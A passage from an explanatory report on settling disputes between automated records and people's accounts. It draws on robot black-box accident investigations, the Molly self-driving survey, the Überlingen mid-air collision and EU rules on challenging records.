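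The long period is useful because some checks are slow, such as the daughter's check on missed doses, which needed ten months of records. However, years of lid records also show when Anna gets up, when she goes away and whether she is becoming forgetful, all of which could interest an insurer. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) listed the choice of data, the period they should cover and the protection of privacy as research questions. The 2022 draft partly answered the first question, but it has no rules on privacy or on who may have access.

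### Combining the record with interviews

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues use a fictional case to show how investigators would work. An elderly woman called Rose falls from a chair in her kitchen, and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. A neighbour finds her on the floor. The paramedic notices the robot wandering aimlessly, and Rose cannot remember where it was when she fell.

The investigators interview everybody who saw Rose that day and extract the last 24 hours of data from the black box. The data show that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the sensors in Rose's home. It asked for help aloud several times, but Rose probably did not understand the problem. Some of the robot's own sensors were also producing errors. The log cannot explain these errors, but the cleaner mentions that she regularly wiped the whole robot with disinfectant, as the housing complex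 required. She noticed nothing unusual about the robot, so neither her statement nor the log would have been enough alone.

The black box also had no record of Rose's fall, because the fall detection had failed. A relative who treated the log as complete might have concluded that she had not fallen.

The investigators work out causes by drawing a "why-because graph", which links one event to the next only if the second would not have happened without the first. In Anna's case, the entry would still be there if she had opened the lid and thrown the pill away. The family can establish this without deciding whether to believe her.

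Air accident investigators keep this kind of inquiry separate from any attempt to assign blame, and the authorities may not use what the investigators collect to punish individuals. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues would apply the same principle to robots. A family could also follow it. Anna may be more willing to say "I might have forgotten" if she knows that her relatives will not use the admission as a reason to move her into a care home. The principle is much harder to apply when an employer suspects a clerk of theft, because the employer is trying to assign blame from the start.

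They suggest a team of five for a serious robot accident, including one of the manufacturer's senior engineers. The engineer would know the system best but also have an interest in the result, so somebody independent should extract the data. In 2020 no agency had the job of investigating social robots. If the dispute is only about a pill, a daughter and a pharmacist will have to investigate it themselves.

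### What the staged accidents found

The RoboTIPS project, led by Jirotka with Winfield, tested the method by staging accidents. In a pilot in April 2022, five volunteers acted out a version of Rose's story with a Pepper robot. Only the person who played the victim knew the whole plot. Two investigators then inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and read the black box data. Winfield writes that the testimony was not always reliable but that the investigators correctly worked out the robot's role. According to RoboTIPS, a second pair of investigators also worked it out in July 2022. In a June 2023 simulation, investigators found that a software virus had made a toy robot dog misbehave and distress a girl who was attached to it. The team simulated only the investigation of her distress, because acting out the psychological harm would have been unethical.

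*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest of these exercises to Anna's dispute. Two warehouse workers, Paul and Mike, get into a scuffle while Paul is wearing an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps him lift boxes. Mike falls and says Paul used its strength to push him on purpose. Paul says he did not push him. Paul then goes back to work alone, drops a box on his face and is knocked out. He says the exoskeleton stopped responding, while his manager thinks he was upset and made a wrong movement.

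The black box took 12 readings a second from the exoskeleton. The readings showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which supported Paul's account. But a fault that day had kept the box from recording data from the muscle-activity sensors, so the investigators could not be confident. Even a complete record might not have settled the matter, because the sensors covered only the elbows and upper arms, and a person can shove somebody with a shoulder.

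In the second accident, every reading dropped to zero when Paul fell, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. This supported Paul's account over his manager's, and it was correct, since cutting the power was part of the plan. However, the zeros were weaker evidence than the paper suggests. It calls them unambiguous, but later recommends a regular "heartbeat" signal because a record full of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed. The conclusion was safe because Paul had independently described an exoskeleton that would not move, and the paramedic had found it stiff.

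Afterwards, the investigators thought they should have read the data before the interviews so that they could ask better questions. They also worried that a log can be persuasive but misleading because it is incomplete. Both concerns are reasonable, and two rounds of interviews would address them. Anna's daughter could write down what her mother remembers before either of them looks at the log, then read the log and go back with specific questions. Anna could then explain a time the lid was opened that she had not thought to mention.

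These exercises show that investigators can use a black box, but not how much it helps. The team that designed the recorder also staged the accidents, and no group of investigators worked without the data. A better test would give some teams both the log and the witnesses, and others only the witnesses. Staged accidents suit this test because the organisers know what happened. Investigators also found the exoskeleton's data hard to interpret and asked for a tool to display them, so a family with a raw file from a robot would probably struggle.

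### The Molly problem

Sometimes there is no human account to compare with the machine's. In the "Molly problem", an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone, and nobody else sees it. A survey based on this scenario asked people what should happen next and what the car's software should be able to recall.

Balcombe (2022), who chaired the UN telecommunication agency's group on AI for driving, presented the results. Most respondents expected the software to recall the time of the collision (99%), its speed at that moment (98%), whether it had detected Molly (96%) and when it had recognised her as a human (90%). For near misses, 88% expected similar recall. If software cannot recall such things, 73% expected it to be banned from driving, 15% were unsure and 12% did not expect a ban.

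The 73% figure is weak evidence of what the public wants. According to ITU's *"The Molly Problem" at a glance*, anybody could take the survey online and the results were preliminary. People who seek out a survey about self-driving cars may care more than most about the cars' safety, and everyone who answered first had to imagine an injured child. Balcombe's slides do not give the number of respondents.

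The respondents' expectations are still a good guide to what a record should contain, because they distinguish detecting an object from recognizing it as a human. Suppose the car detected an object four seconds before the collision but classed it as a human only half a second before. It had plenty of warning but misclassified what it detected. A car that detected nothing until the last half-second has a different fault, though both might report that a pedestrian "suddenly appeared". If Molly recovers and says that she crossed slowly, the recorded times could support her.

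A second study, summarised in ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), found that most participants believed self-driving cars would stop, call the police and record the scene after an accident, although regulations did not yet ensure this. Participants were more willing to say they wanted these abilities than to pay for them, so manufacturers might not supply them unless the law required it.

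In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, which require vehicles to carry a data storage system and make safety-relevant data available for oversight (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). An official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*). The car-parts industry objects that storing more data than is essential would raise costs and complicate vehicles (CLEPA, *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework*, 2026).

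One way to limit the data is to keep images only from around an event. During the drafting, a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would have required images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. A care robot that did the same whenever the lid opened would store 14 seconds of video per pill instead of a whole day in Anna's kitchen. But if she carried the pill to the armchair first, the video would end before she swallowed it. The method also depends on detecting the event, so a car that doesn't register hitting Molly, or a robot that misses Rose's fall, would save no images.

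### Rules made in advance

Another approach is to decide in advance which source people should follow. Aviation did this for conflicts between a controller and a cockpit collision warning. In one such conflict, over Überlingen in 2002, the crew of a Tupolev obeyed the controller, descended and collided with a Boeing.

The warning systems on the two aircraft exchange signals so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The instructions are safe only if both crews follow them. The Boeing's descent would have worked if the Tupolev had climbed. A crew may judge sensibly whether the warning or the controller's order is more reliable, but the other crew can't know what it has decided. According to FlightGlobal's account of the official German report, the only procedure the system allows after a warning is to follow it.

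Pilots did not all have the same rule at the time. DW reported after the crash that pilots had instructions in an International Civil Aviation Organisation (ICAO) document to follow the warning, while Russian officials said their crews were expected to consider both instructions before deciding. Albright (2012), in *Case study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, writes that American regulations were clear on this point but ICAO's did not address it. Both accounts may be right, because the document DW describes seems to have set training objectives rather than binding rules. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board missed each other by about 35 feet after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that conflicted with its collision-avoidance system.

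The European air traffic agency Eurocontrol says that the warning takes priority over everything except basics such as not flying into the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. Mid-air collisions are so rare that a few years without another one would be weak evidence that the rule works. The better argument for the rule is that the paired instructions fail if either crew ignores them.

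Such a rule suits conflicts where people have seconds to act, the machine measures the thing in dispute, and others rely on those people to respond predictably. The presumption that a computer is right is also a priority rule, but a sub-postmaster's trial met none of these conditions. Nobody's safety depended on a quick answer, and Horizon recorded what the software had calculated, not what had happened to the cash. The court had months to examine each case, and a mistake could send an innocent person to prison.

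Anna's dispute needs both a rule set in advance and a record to check afterward. At six in the evening she has to decide whether to take another pill. Her pharmacist can settle that beforehand with a rule for each medicine, such as "If in doubt, skip it" for a blood thinner and perhaps the opposite for a drug that is harmless in a double dose. The family can find out the next day what happened at 4 pm by counting the pills and reading the log. Aviation also uses both. Pilots must respond to a warning within seconds, while the German investigators at the BFU took 22 months to publish *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) on the collision.

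A rule also needs written exceptions, like Eurocontrol's for the ground. The pharmacist's rule should have the family ring for advice if the robot lost power that afternoon or Anna was in hospital. Without written exceptions, people either follow the rule when it is obviously wrong or begin to make their own exceptions, until they no longer treat it as a rule.

### The right to challenge a record

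People can dispute a record only if they know it exists. If the robot sends "missed dose" to Anna's doctor without telling her, she cannot object. Once she knows about the entry, she needs access to the evidence behind it and someone who can change the outcome. Narinder Aujla could call the Post Office's helpline, but its staff told him to carry his loss forward and seemed to have no power to question the figure.

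European data protection law already gives Anna some rights over records a company holds about her. She can ask for a copy of her personal data, normally within a month, and have inaccurate data corrected. If she disputes an entry's accuracy, she can also require the company to stop using that entry while it checks, with some exceptions. These rights do not oblige the company to collect evidence that would show who was right, so if it stored only the word "taken", she will receive only that word.

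The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with part of that gap. Systems that it classes as high-risk must be able to record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. High-risk systems include AI that employers use to evaluate or dismiss workers, and AI in some medical devices. For most systems, the Act sets out the purposes of the logs, such as tracing risks, but does not specify what they must record. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on security cameras. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. In a case like Trevis Williams's, such a log would show who had checked the match, but not whether they had looked at his height.

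The Act would probably not help the people in this report's two main examples of a disputed entry. A rule that writes "taken" whenever a lid opens, or an accounting program that adds up transactions, is ordinary software, which the Act does not count as AI. Six months is also shorter than the ten months Anna's daughter needs to test her log. The duties for systems used to manage workers were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

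The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, goes further for people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Suppose the app shows that a courier never reached a customer's door, but she says she did. A human, not software, must decide whether to close her account, and the platform must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can discuss the facts with a contact person who has the necessary authority. She can also ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate her.

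A reviewer who looks only at the app's location record will probably agree with the app. To check that record, he needs evidence the app did not produce, such as the customer's answer, a photograph of the parcel or the phone's own location history. He also needs to be able to disagree without risking his job, and the directive protects people who oversee the systems from dismissal for overriding them.

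An organisation could test whether its reviews work by adding invented cases with known errors to reviewers' workload. The overturn rate alone would not show this, because a rate of 5% could mean that the system is nearly always right or that reviewers nearly always defer to it. Suppose reviewers overturned 5% of disputed entries and caught 16 of 40 planted errors, or 40%. If they rarely overturned correct entries and real errors were about as hard to spot as planted ones, that 5% would be about 40% of all the wrong entries. About 12.5% of disputed entries would then be wrong, and reviewers would be turning away three in five people who had a good case.
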